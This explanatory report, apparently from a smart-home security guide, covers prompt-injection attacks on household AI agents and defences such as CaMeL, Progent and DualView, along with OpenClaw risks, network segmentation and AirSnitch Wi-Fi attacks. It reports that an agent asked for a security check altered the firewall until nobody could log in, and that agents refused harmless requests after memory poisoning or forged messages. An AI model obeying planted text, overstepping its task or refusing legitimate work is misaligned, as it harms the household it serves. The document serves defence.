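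Filters also look for text that reads like a command, so they can miss false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared planted instructions with forged data in tests of an agent running GPT-5.2. With no added defence, planted instructions succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time and forged data 49.1 per cent. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 forged-data attacks, which then succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time.

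An attacker who knows the defence can get past it much more often than a fixed set of test messages can. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way to train models to resist injection, but warns against using it in place of access control or sandboxing.

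### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Designers can instead assume that planted text will fool whichever model reads it, and give that model no control over anything. When a user asks an ordinary assistant to "read my mail and set the heating for when I get home", the same model reads the mail and controls the devices, so a line planted in the mail can lead it to operate the lock.

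The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models:

1. The acting model sees the owner's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It plans to fetch today's messages, find the arrival time and set the heating to 20°C for that time.
2. Ordinary software fetches the messages and passes them to a reading model that has no tools.
3. The reading model returns an arrival time. The acting model can refer to this answer by a label but never sees it.
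4. The software checks that the answer is a time and puts it into the heating command.

An email with instructions to unlock the door can only corrupt the reading model's answer, because the plan contains no command for the lock and the email cannot add one.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading outside text. The proofs compare the agent with an imaginary copy that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the copy would not. By this standard, an agent can send the owner's calendar to a stranger and still be secure, if the owner told it to send the calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting.

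One of the proofs shows that an agent is secure, whatever the plan, if by the time it reads its first untrusted message the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that planted text could misuse. The proof assumes that each planted instruction produces a single command and that secrets do not affect when the model obeys. Withdrawing the tools after the first message is too late, because the model may already have obeyed it. In the example household, the restricted session for mail should therefore begin before the assistant opens anything.

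Dongol's results concern leaks of private data and exclude attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so they do not prove that a door will stay locked. The mechanism should still help, because a blocked command cannot open the lock.

The proofs also show how approvals can go wrong. Suppose the owner approves a reply to an email, and the software records only that the agent may send one message. Planted text can make the agent use that approval to send private data first, and the software then blocks the real reply. Having the owner approve the exact message prevents this. In a home, approving "set the heating to 20°C at 6 pm" is safer than approving one use of the heating tool.

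The two-model design cannot handle tasks whose steps depend on what an email says. For example, the acting model cannot follow a boiler engineer's emailed instructions because it never reads them. *Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation by letting the reading agent send short hints to the acting agent. Longer hints make the system more useful but give an attacker more opportunity to influence the acting agent. The design did well in tests but has no formal security guarantee.

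### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

A two-model assistant can still put a dangerous value into a permitted command. If the owner asks it to send the boiler's service report to the engineer who wrote last week, a stranger posing as the engineer could supply the address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check on the origin of each value. The acting model writes its plan as a small program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. It could use a time from an email to schedule the heating but refuse to use one to schedule the door lock, and it could ask the owner before sending a report to an address that came from a message.

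CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a command or replace one with another. Narisetty and colleagues report its results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so an assistant built this way would cost more to run and probably answer more slowly.

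The CaMeL paper describes ways an attacker can extract information without changing the plan. For example, an attacker can trigger an error and learn something from what the program does next. CaMeL is also not designed to stop planted text from corrupting a summary that the owner reads.

### Progent checks each command against rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and the values it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. For the heating request, the rules might allow the agent to search today's mail and to set the heating between 16 and 21°C. Progent would then block a call to the lock, even if a planted message led the agent to make it.

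A language model writes the first set of rules from the owner's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could fool this model too, so a program called a solver checks whether each change would allow any new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the rules. Any change that widens them needs approval, so the model cannot expand the set of permitted calls on its own, however badly it goes wrong.

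On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the agent remained about as useful. On the ASB benchmark, it cut the share from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Both tests simulated a careless owner who approved every request to loosen the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every request to loosen them on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval.

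Other researchers have found Progent less practical. Narisetty and colleagues ran it three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model. Successful attacks fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written to mislead the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, though the researchers acknowledge that the disguise may have weakened it. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

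Progent also depends on correct rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and that hostile text may cause the automatic updates to loosen the rules. An owner who approves every request without reading it removes most of the protection against such loosening.

### Attacks that change the task without replacing it

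Both systems stop an email from turning a heating request into a command for the lock, but neither can verify the arrival time in the email. A stranger can exploit this without giving the assistant any instruction, by writing "your train now gets in at 2 pm". The assistant reads the email, calls the heating tool and chooses a permitted temperature, as the owner asked, and heats an empty house for four hours.

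In November 2026, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon tested attacks of this kind in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They built 90 cases in which an outsider tries to corrupt a decision that the agent has to make anyway. In one, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 when the shop's records show an authorised refund of $899.99. The user always specifies which record should settle the matter, so the agent can get the right answer. The team ran 1,433 versions of the attacks against five models, none of which is among the strongest now available.

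| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 98.5% | 10.4% |
| Using a model to remove suspicious text | 98.0% | 6.6% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% |

Progent made little difference to the attacks, and that difference may be due to chance. It blocked only five of 64 tampered commands from one model and three of 52 from another. The tampered commands used tools the task required, and their values came from text the agent was supposed to read.

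CaMeL cut successful attacks by 92 per cent, but it also cut task completion by 86 per cent. Much of its apparent safety may therefore have come from doing very little. The researchers wrote CaMeL's policies for this test themselves, and a different set might have allowed more tasks.

The gap between CaMeL's 77 per cent on AgentDojo and 13.3 per cent here also reflects the choice of tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that older benchmarks mostly use tasks whose steps follow from the user's request alone, which favours defences that ignore outside text. They judged 34 of 41 published defences unable to handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

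Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark for such tasks and tested eight defences with the model GPT-4o-mini. Progent nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to a different tool, but it did little against altered values or false conditions. For example, if a user asked the agent to turn the heating down if everyone is away, a message could falsely claim that everyone is away. Progent's usefulness score also fell below 0.3 out of 1.

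The filter that removes suspicious text worked best among the defences that left the agent useful, but it was weakest against false claims about the current situation, such as a wrong arrival time. In the Amazon tests, these claims succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time against the filter, while attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating data from instructions misses attacks that manipulate the context and stops agents from behaving appropriately. This objection is strong for an assistant that must act on its owner's mail, but weaker for the many household commands that need no outside text, such as turning off the lights.

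Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The household could take the arrival time from the owner's phone or from calendar entries that the owner created, and confirm any time given in someone else's email before using it. It could be less strict when a lie would do little harm. A false arrival time wastes a few hours of heating, but a false time in a request to let the plumber in could open the door to a burglar.

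### Saved text that returns as trusted text

Separating the two models can also fail when the assistant saves outside text and reads it later. Suppose it copies part of an email, including text planted by an attacker, into a file of household notes. When it opens the file the next morning, the notes look like the household's own, so the planted text reaches the acting model without a warning label.

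*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) calls this stored injection and extends the separation to files, commands, network traffic and messages between agents. The system keeps two versions of whatever the agent writes. People and ordinary programs see the original text, while the agent sees a symbol in place of anything that came from an untrusted source, even after saving it and reading it back.

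DualView is a plug-in for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It blocked every attack in the researchers' tests, including stored ones, and the agent was nearly as useful as it was without the plug-in. DualView does not have to recognise an attack because it hides all untrusted text from the acting model. But a symbol that stands for a false arrival time can still get into the heating command, and the acting model cannot detect that the time looks odd.

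Memory needs similar protection. Failure First's *Your Agent, Their Asset* summarises a study of OpenClaw in which poisoning any one kind of information that the agent keeps between sessions raised the success rate of attacks from 24.6 per cent to between 64 and 74 per cent. No defence the researchers tried removed the problem.

### Isolating the program: the case of OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an AI agent, attracted millions of users within weeks in early 2026. It can read files, run commands, send email and take requests through chat apps, and owners can extend it with add-ons called skills. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) lists emails, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats among the places where such an agent can encounter planted instructions.

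*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated several failures. A malicious skill replaced a legitimate one, so a harmless request produced output the attacker controlled. A false rule planted in memory made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. In a case with no attacker, a request for a basic security check led the agent to change the firewall and stop services until nobody could get into the system. These demonstrations do not show how often owners encounter such problems.

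The protections built into OpenClaw are only partly reliable. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) found OpenClaw's keyword-based protections inadequate because attackers can reword their instructions. Deng and colleagues note that owners can turn off both the sandbox and the check on skills' digital signatures. An owner who turns them off to get a useful skill working may forget to turn them back on.

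*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compares cleaning the agent's input with requiring every action to follow from the user's instructions. Cleaning works best on obvious commands, such as one in an email's footer. The second approach covers all five of the paper's attack types, but the paper's version relies partly on training the model to follow the rule, which gives less assurance than a check in separate software.

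An owner can also add protection outside the agent, where it is harder for hijacked software to change. A container limits the files and programs the agent can use but shares the core of the computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is usually a stronger barrier. With either one, the owner has to avoid giving the agent access to the whole home folder or to the controls of the host computer.

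| Measure | What it can prevent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Reading the laptop's other files and saved logins | Use any tool the agent has |
| Credentials held by a separate program | Copying an access token for later use | Send commands while steering the agent |
| Approved list of internet destinations | Sending data to an unknown server | Send data through an approved service, such as email |
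| Few skills, each checked before installation | Running a malicious add-on | Steer the agent through a message |
| Owner's approval for new memories | Leaving an instruction for later sessions | Influence the current session |

Keeping credentials in a separate program matters because even a skill that isn't malicious can leak them. Deng and colleagues describe skills that exposed passwords and access tokens while running. If the agent sends its request to a small program that adds the token, neither the model nor the skill ever holds the token. The program that limits the assistant's commands to the hub could also add the token.

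The destination list should be short, and for this household it might contain the model provider, the mail service and the program that guards the hub. Such a list would have stopped the attackers who had Gemini open a web address they controlled, and could stop an agent from silently switching to an unlisted cloud model. A list that includes a general file-sharing site is much weaker, because an attacker can have an account there too.

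Skills call for the same caution as other software. Deng and colleagues cite an audit of user-contributed skills in which about 26 per cent had security flaws. If a household installed ten skills chosen at random from such a collection, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one had a flaw. A flaw is not necessarily malicious or easy to exploit, but an owner who wants help only with heating and a calendar has little reason to install ten skills. The agent should not be able to install skills itself.

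In the example household, isolation reduces the number of components a malicious email can reach. In the original set-up, the email could reach seven of the other nine. If the household ran OpenClaw on the laptop with full access to its files and commands, the email could also reach the laptop, bringing the total to eight. A well-configured virtual machine would bring the number back to seven, and the restricted mail session described earlier would reduce it to three. With a fixed plan for the heating request, the boiler would be the only device the email could affect.

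### Why a perfect sandbox still lets the agent open the door

Suppose the agent cannot escape from its virtual machine, copy a token or contact an unapproved address, but the owner has allowed it to unlock the front door for deliveries. At 3 a.m. it concludes from an email that a courier is waiting. It sends the usual command, the separate program adds the token, and the hub unlocks the door.

The sandbox is working as designed. It blocks the agent from using anything the owner has not allowed, and the owner has allowed it to use the lock.

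*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in email. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, planted text can make the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message. The paper recommends using CaMeL's checks on individual tool calls alongside the sandbox. The program that guards the hub could reject any front-door unlock command that depends on an email, unless the owner approves that exact command on a phone.

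## Does dividing the home network stop a compromise from spreading?

Limiting what the assistant can do does not stop an infected TV box, which sends its own traffic across the home network. Segmentation means dividing a network so that devices in one part cannot open connections to devices in another. Segmentation can keep the TV box from reaching devices in other parts of the network if the router enforces the division. It does not stop a harmful command sent over a permitted connection, such as the assistant's link to the hub.

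### What devices on an ordinary home network can reach

Devices behind a typical home router can contact each other freely. For *In the Room Where It Happens*, Girish, Hu and colleagues (2023) put 93 smart-home devices in a laboratory arranged like a studio flat. They recorded the traffic for five days with nobody present, and again during 7,191 interactions such as voice commands. Forty-three of the devices directly contacted at least one other.

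Much of the local traffic was discovery, in which devices announce themselves or look for other devices on the network. Amazon Echo speakers scanned every address on the network daily. Only 58 per cent of the devices responded to these general scans, but every device responded when a speaker contacted it individually. The names devices announced often included a model or a permanent hardware address, and some included the owner's name.

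TP-Link products exposed much more, sending the home's latitude and longitude, unencrypted, to any device that requested them. Earlier research had shown that a program on the same network could control the products without logging in. A Microseven camera also gave the researchers' scanning software a snapshot without a password. The scans found 61 devices with open ports, where a device accepts connections. An open port is not necessarily a weakness, and the team did not try to exploit every flaw its software flagged.

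Apps on a phone can scan the home network too. About 9 per cent of the 2,335 Android apps in the study did so, mostly for a legitimate reason such as finding a device to control. One rewards game contained third-party code that sent a message to every address in a range that many home routers use.

The laboratory was far more crowded than a normal home. In separate data from volunteers, the median household had three such devices. The laboratory recordings also date from 2022, and some devices may have lacked updates. But more recent work by Ganiuly and colleagues describes the same basic problem, citing several studies in which devices relaxed their security checks for local connections and trusted anything that had joined the network.

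Dividing the network reduces the number of other devices that each device can attack. A home with 20 devices on one network has 380 one-way routes between them (20 × 19). Two separate networks of ten devices have 180 routes, and four networks of five have 80. Giving every device its own network removes all the routes except those the owner chooses to allow.

### Guest networks

A guest network is a second Wi-Fi name and password on the same router. It should let visitors use the internet without reaching the household's own devices, and an owner can put a TV box on it for the same reason. Almost all popular routers offer one, according to Ben-Gurion University's *New Cyberattack Warning For Millions Of Home Internet Routers*. It takes a few minutes to switch on. Good figures on how many households use one for their devices are hard to find.

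Putting untrusted devices on the guest network means they share it with visitors' devices. A friend's phone with a hidden relay app, like the one in Krebs's account of Kimwolf, could then infect a TV box on that network. Visitors' devices and household gadgets need separate networks, which some routers cannot provide.

The router may also fail to keep the networks separate. Every router in the Ben-Gurion survey, whatever its brand or price, let some communication cross between the guest and main networks. The researchers concluded that only separate hardware could guarantee isolation.

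### Separate virtual networks

A virtual local area network (VLAN) lets one router and one set of cables carry several networks. The equipment labels each piece of traffic with the network it belongs to, and a firewall controls which traffic may pass between networks. Compared with a basic guest network, VLANs give the owner more networks and more control over exceptions. For example, the owner can let a laptop open a connection to a printer without letting the printer open one to the laptop.

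*Lightweight Dataset for Decoy Development to Improve IoT Security* (2024) describes a home network with a camera, smart plugs, light bulbs and Alexa devices on their own VLAN. The rest of the network kept working normally, and the researchers could monitor the devices' traffic separately.

Many owners would need different equipment to copy this arrangement. Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *AirSnitch* that only a few of the routers and access points they analysed seemed to support VLANs without new software. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, adds the feature to many models, but installing it and writing firewall rules takes an enthusiast's skills.

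Dividing the home network does seem to limit how far a compromise spreads. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) cites tests of smart-home networks in which stronger segmentation left fewer devices compromised. It also cites a study in which fine-grained segmentation caused very little delay and no data loss. The benefit in a particular home depends on whether an attacker needs to cross the network.

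### Blocking traffic between wireless devices

Client isolation is a router setting that blocks traffic between devices on the same Wi-Fi network but still lets each device use the internet. In principle, it is stricter than a guest network or a VLAN, because it separates a TV box from a camera even when both use the same Wi-Fi name. Many home routers have the setting, but the Wi-Fi standard does not define it. The SANS Institute points out that manufacturers therefore enforce it in different ways.

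Zhou and colleagues tested client isolation on five recent home routers and two free router systems, DD-WRT and OpenWrt. Their attacks, which they named AirSnitch, bypassed it on all seven. The attacker must already be on the Wi-Fi, so Cisco's *Review and Recommendations for AirSnitch* calls these insider attacks. An infected TV box on the home Wi-Fi already has that access.

One AirSnitch method uses the key that protects Wi-Fi broadcasts. Every device on the network normally shares this key, so an attacker can use it to encrypt a message and send it directly to a victim, bypassing the router's filter. Phones and computers running Android, iOS and macOS all responded to such messages.

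Another method, gateway bouncing, exploits routers that block direct traffic between devices but not indirect traffic. The attacker sends a packet to the gateway, the device that connects the home to the internet, with the victim's IP address as the final destination. The gateway then forwards the packet to the victim. This worked between devices on the main network with all seven routers.

An attacker can also intercept traffic by connecting with a copy of the victim's hardware address. The router then sends the attacker data meant for the victim. On a Netgear router, an attacker restricted to the guest network needed about two seconds to start intercepting all traffic to and from a victim on the main network. The victim's YouTube video kept playing without significant lag.

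The table shows which routers kept a guest device away from the main network.

| Router or software | Could a guest device send traffic to the main network? | Could it intercept traffic there? |
|---|---|---|
| Netgear Nighthawk X6 R8000 | Yes | Yes |
| D-Link DIR-3040 | Yes | Yes |
| TP-Link Archer AXE75 | Yes | Yes |
| ASUS RT-AX57 | Yes | Only what the victim sent |
| Tenda RX2 Pro | Yes | Not what the victim received; the other direction could not be tested |
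| DD-WRT | No | No |
| OpenWrt | No | No |

DD-WRT and OpenWrt did better because their recommended guest settings put the two networks on separate internal switches. The researchers also put the guest network of a TP-Link business access point on its own VLAN, which defeated all the AirSnitch techniques. A well-configured VLAN is therefore a stronger barrier than client isolation, although it does not separate devices on the same VLAN. Two access points with different Wi-Fi names are not enough if both connect to the same undivided wired network.

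These results may be somewhat worse than a typical home would see. The team used each router as an access point behind a separate gateway, and a router that does both jobs might block some of the bounced traffic. The team also assumed an attacker with several Wi-Fi radios, while malware on a cheap TV box may have only one. An attacker who gets a packet to a laptop must still exploit a weakness in the laptop to take control of it.

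Manufacturers have responded unevenly. On 5 April 2026, D-Link released test firmware that it called a partial fix for its M60 router, but it will not fix the DIR-3040, which it no longer supports (CyberInsider, *D-Link releases security fixes to address AirSnitch Wi-Fi attack threat*, 2026). Peplink reports that version 8.6.0 of its router firmware solves the problem when client isolation is on. LANCOM, which makes business equipment, added an option to randomise the broadcast keys.

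Other companies mainly advise customers to change their settings. Sophos' *Advisory* (2026) says that the risk to its access points depends on the attack, the wireless mode and the network's design. Grandstream's *AirSnitch Wi-Fi Client Isolation Risks and Recommended Network Hardening* (2026) recommends private passwords, among other measures, for the broadcast-key flaw. Few home users will read these notices. Those with an unsupported router may have to replace it.

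### One network per device

Giving each device its own network would separate the TV box from the camera without relying on client isolation, but the devices might stop working. In *Dissecting IoT Device Provisioning Process*, Fezeu, Salo and colleagues (2023) tested this with smart bulbs from three makers.

Normally, the owner types the home's Wi-Fi name and password into the maker's phone app. The app gets a temporary token from the maker's server and broadcasts the name, password and token to the bulb, encoding them in the lengths of a series of packets. The bulb joins the Wi-Fi and uses the token to register with the server.

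The researchers used an OpenWrt router to create an extra Wi-Fi network for each device or group of devices, each with an invented name and its own password. Setup succeeded every time, because a bulb joins an invented network the same way it joins the home's usual one. This also kept the main Wi-Fi password off the maker's servers, so a thief who broke into those servers could not use the password to join the main network.

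The bulbs still worked because the phone app controlled them through the maker's servers rather than over the home network. The study did not include speakers, televisions or hubs, which often need local connections. It tested whether devices could be set up on separate networks, but not whether an attacker could cross from one to another.

Dozens of Wi-Fi names would be a nuisance. Some routers instead offer one name with a different password for each device, and use the password to decide which segment the device joins. In a support reply titled *Airsnitch*, the firewall maker Firewalla recommends either separate names or separate passwords. Separate passwords also help on networks that use WPA2, an older but common form of Wi-Fi security. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows a shared WPA2 password can work out another device's session key and read its Wi-Fi traffic.

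This level of separation is still unusual. *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) describes its use with connected devices as limited. However, the paper deals with robots and industrial settings, where specialists run the network, and home owners have less help.

Devices also join and leave the network. Salayma (2023), in *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments*, criticises security guidance that assumes the user controls every device on the network. A sensible default is to give any unfamiliar device only internet access until the owner decides which part of the network it belongs on.

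### Rules published by the maker

Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), which the internet standard RFC 8520 defines, replaces the owner's guesses with a list from the maker. A smart bulb needs very few connections, so its maker can list them all and the home network can block everything else. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (2026) describes the process:

1. The maker writes the rules in a file, signs it cryptographically and publishes it on a server.
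2. The device announces the file's web address when it joins the home network.
3. A MUD controller in the home downloads the file and checks the signature.
4. The controller turns the contents into rules that the network can enforce.

A MUD rule might let a camera connect only to one named server on one port. This can be stricter than giving each device its own network, which normally still lets the device reach the whole internet. A camera that can contact only its maker is of little use to a botnet operator who wants to flood someone else's website.

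The lists are too long for most owners to write by hand. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (2026) uses profiles that a research tool generated for 28 devices. They contain 1,023 rules in total, or about 37 per device.

Most makers have not published profiles for their devices. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that identified this as the main barrier to adoption. Researchers have built versions for home Wi-Fi routers and for Thread, a low-power radio network that many Matter devices use (*FIDEM* (2026) lists several). These versions do little for a household whose devices have no profiles.

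Even if every maker took part, MUD would still rely on their honesty. A company that sells infected TV boxes could sign a file that permits everything. A hijacked device might also announce the address of a more permissive profile, so *FIDEM* proposes a way to bind each profile securely to its device. MUD also suits laptops and televisions poorly, because they legitimately connect to thousands of servers.

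### What separation breaks

Owners often notice segmentation when the television disappears from their phone's list of screens for casting. The phone finds screens by sending a query to the whole local network. Of the devices that Girish and colleagues tested, 44 per cent used a discovery system called mDNS and 32 per cent used another called SSDP. Routers do not normally pass mDNS or SSDP messages from one network to another.

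Matter has the same difficulty because its devices also announce themselves over mDNS and its controllers send commands over the home network. If the owner moves a Matter plug to a separate network, the controller may no longer find it, even though the plug still works. Girish and colleagues criticised Matter for treating the local network as trusted and for revealing hardware addresses in its announcements. The access lists on Matter devices still limit who can command them, but they do not hide the devices from others on the network.

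The owner can restore casting by running an mDNS repeater, which copies discovery messages between the networks, and adding a firewall rule that lets phones open connections to the television. The firewall also lets replies through, but the television still cannot open a connection to a phone or laptop. However, the repeater again lets an infected television learn the names of devices on the other network.

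The owner may not know which connections an app needs. Casting a film from a streaming service may work while casting a video stored on the phone fails, because the television has to fetch the video from the phone on the other network. The quickest fix is to allow all traffic between the two networks or to move the television back to the main one. Either choice again lets a compromise spread to the main network, and the household has no reason to revisit it once casting works.

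### Example rules for five devices

These rules assume that each device has its own segment and that the router blocks every new connection not in the table. The router allows replies, and every device can get a network address, the time and the addresses of internet servers from it. Fezeu and colleagues note that many makers preset their devices to use their own address-lookup servers, so some products may need another exception.

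| Device | May open a connection to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TV box | The internet, but nothing in the home | Films and apps come from many different servers |
| Camera | Its maker's servers | Remote viewing, alerts and updates |
| Robot vacuum | Its maker's servers | Control from the phone app, and updates |
| Hub | Camera and vacuum | Sending commands and reading their state |
| Hub | Its maker's servers | Updates |
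| Smart speaker | The assistant provider's servers | Understanding speech and running the model |
| Smart speaker | Hub | Passing on commands for devices |

The camera and the vacuum cannot open connections to the hub, so the hub has to check them for updates. If a camera needs to report movement immediately, the owner could let it connect to the hub, but only on the port that receives alerts. The household's phones and laptop stay on the main network and are allowed to connect to the hub to change settings and to the TV box to cast.

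The rules protect the household better than they protect anyone else. An infected TV box could still take part in a DDoS attack or relay a stranger's traffic, because the rules leave it the broad internet access it needs to play films. If the owner uses only two streaming services, limiting the box to their servers would help, but such services often change their servers.

A permitted connection can also carry an attack. A hijacked camera could try to exploit a flaw in the hub's software by sending a malformed reply to a status request. This is much harder than an attack that can reach every open port on the hub, but it is still a reason to keep the hub updated.

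### Routes through the hub and the cloud

The hub has to reach devices in several segments, so anyone who can command it can reach them too. Suppose an attacker's email leads the assistant to start the vacuum. The speaker or the provider's server contacts the hub, the hub contacts the vacuum, and the firewall allows each connection, as it would if the owner had asked. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall cannot read the command.

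The router can't block the hub's command to unlock the door, because the hub sends it by short-range radio, which bypasses the router. Only the hub, the lock or software that checks the assistant's request can refuse the command.

An intruder who takes over the hub's software can also use the hub to hack other devices on the network. If the hub is allowed to open connections to every segment, the intruder could attack a laptop from it. The example rules therefore let the hub contact only its maker's servers, the camera and the vacuum.

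Commands can also get around the division between segments through the makers' cloud services. A speaker and a vacuum may be in separate segments, but each stays connected to its maker's servers. If the owner has linked the two accounts, the speaker's provider can send a command to the vacuum's maker, which passes it to the vacuum. At the router, this looks like two normal outgoing connections, with no traffic between the devices.

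Information also takes this route. Girish and colleagues found 13 phone apps that received the hardware addresses of other local devices from servers on the internet. The Alexa app also shared the address of a smart plug that nobody had set up to work with Alexa. These were leaks of data rather than commands, but a firewall between the plug and the phone would not have stopped an address from arriving through the cloud.

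The same limit applies when the security flaw is in the maker's servers. A separate network would not have protected the DJI Romo's camera feed, because the server gave access to it. It would still help if an intruder used a cloud flaw to take full control of a vacuum, as was possible with Shark's, because the intruder could not then attack a laptop on another network.

Owners can close some of these routes by unlinking accounts or by blocking internet access for devices that work locally, but this again makes the devices less convenient. A camera without internet access cannot show the front door to someone at the office, and it may miss security updates.

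### Segmentation in the example household

Suppose the owner puts the TV box in its own network segment and lets it reach the internet but nothing in the home. Its blast radius falls from 9 to 0, because the hub, the camera and the laptop were its only direct links. Narrowing the assistant's permissions had left this figure at 9.

The result depends on details that the owner might overlook. If the camera shares the TV box's segment, the blast radius is 1. If the router has one of the weaknesses that AirSnitch exploits, the TV box may again reach all three of its original neighbours. The owner should also avoid signing in to the TV box with the account that holds the family's mail and calendar. Malware that stole that login could plant a message for the assistant over the internet and, if the assistant still had its original permissions, reach the hub through it.

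Separate networks for other devices are also worth having, because a fully hijacked vacuum on a shared network could be as dangerous as the TV box. Under the example rules, the vacuum could open connections only to its maker's servers.

Dividing the network does not change the attack through the mailbox. With the original permissions, a stranger's email still reaches seven components. The assistant reads the email and opens the shopping account over the internet, and the hub accepts the assistant's commands because the owner wants it to. Blocking the assistant from the hub would reduce the number to two (the assistant and the shopping account), but the household could no longer control its devices by voice.

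## When should one household agent believe another?

Dividing the network does not stop a home's agents from sending each other requests through the hub or their makers' servers. A home could have one agent on the speaker, one on each phone, and one that a vacuum maker runs for its own product. Suppose the vacuum maker's agent tells the home assistant that a technician is coming at 2 pm and asks it to unlock the front door. The assistant has permission to use the lock, but the vacuum maker's agent does not.

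The right response depends on three separate things: whether the vacuum maker's agent really sent the message, whether that agent is allowed to ask for the door to be opened, and whether the request began with someone in the household or with a stranger's text, such as a fake repair booking.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a protected system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output to a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

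The home assistant makes a mistake if it unlocks the door for another agent just because it has permission to unlock it. The software around the assistant should allow a request only if the sender is allowed to ask for the action, the assistant is allowed to perform it, and the person or text behind the request has enough authority.

| Request to the assistant | Sender genuine? | Sender allowed to ask? | Where it began | Response |
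|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum maker's agent: start cleaning at 10 am | Yes | Yes | Owner's schedule | Carry it out |
| Vacuum maker's agent: unlock the door | Yes | No | Repair booking | Refuse |
| Owner's phone agent: unlock the door | Yes | Yes | An email | Ask the owner |
| Unknown program: unlock the door | No | No | Unknown | Discard |

The confused deputy problem also affects the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to give an AI agent tools. Guidance from the Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers can exploit MCP servers that act as intermediaries.

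### Forged messages in a working home

Zhan and colleagues examined how easily a program could fake the sender of a message in their home automation setup. The setup's three agents each had an inbox topic on the MQTT broker, and a person could follow copies of their messages in the chat app Telegram. When the agents cooperated, the records of all 100 commands that the researchers checked included the sender, the time and the action.

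The researchers then sent four kinds of message that the broker should have refused: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a replay of an earlier command, and a safety command published directly to its topic. The broker accepted all four. A rogue program could also write directly to an agent's inbox, so its message would not appear in the Telegram copies.

MQTT is designed to deliver messages, and this broker did not add any check on who wrote them. The broker was not open to the internet, so an attacker would first have needed access to the private network and the broker. In the example household, malware on the laptop might get that access by finding a saved broker password.

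Unexpectedly, the forgeries also made the coordinating agent suspicious of everything on the channel, and it refused genuine commands from its operator until the operator confirmed through Telegram. An attacker could therefore lock a family out of its own system with forgeries so obvious that no agent obeys them. The researchers observed this in one testbed and did not measure how often it happens.

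Honest messages also caused trouble because the agents put copies of shared information in them and then changed their copies separately. Within minutes, the agents were working from different versions. The researchers fixed this with a shared record that tracked versions and flagged conflicts.

### Signatures, single-use numbers and topic permissions

Zhan and colleagues recommend three remedies, which stop different attacks.

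| Message | Signature | Single-use number | Topic permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or false sender | Stops it | Does not stop it | Stops it only if the program may not use that topic |
| Replay of a genuine command | Does not stop it | Stops it | Stops it only if the program may not use that topic |
| Safety command from an agent with no right to send it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops it |
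| Harmful command from a hijacked agent that may send it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

To sign a message, an agent's software combines it with a secret key. The broker checks the result, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message or signed it with a different key. Each agent needs its own key, because if the whole home shared one, any agent could sign as any other.

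An attacker who records a genuine unlock command can replay it later, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the sender includes a number in each command that it will never use again, and the receiver rejects any number it has already seen. The signature has to cover the number, or an attacker could replace it. If the signed message also includes the time and the receiver rejects anything more than 30 seconds old, the receiver needs to remember only recent numbers.

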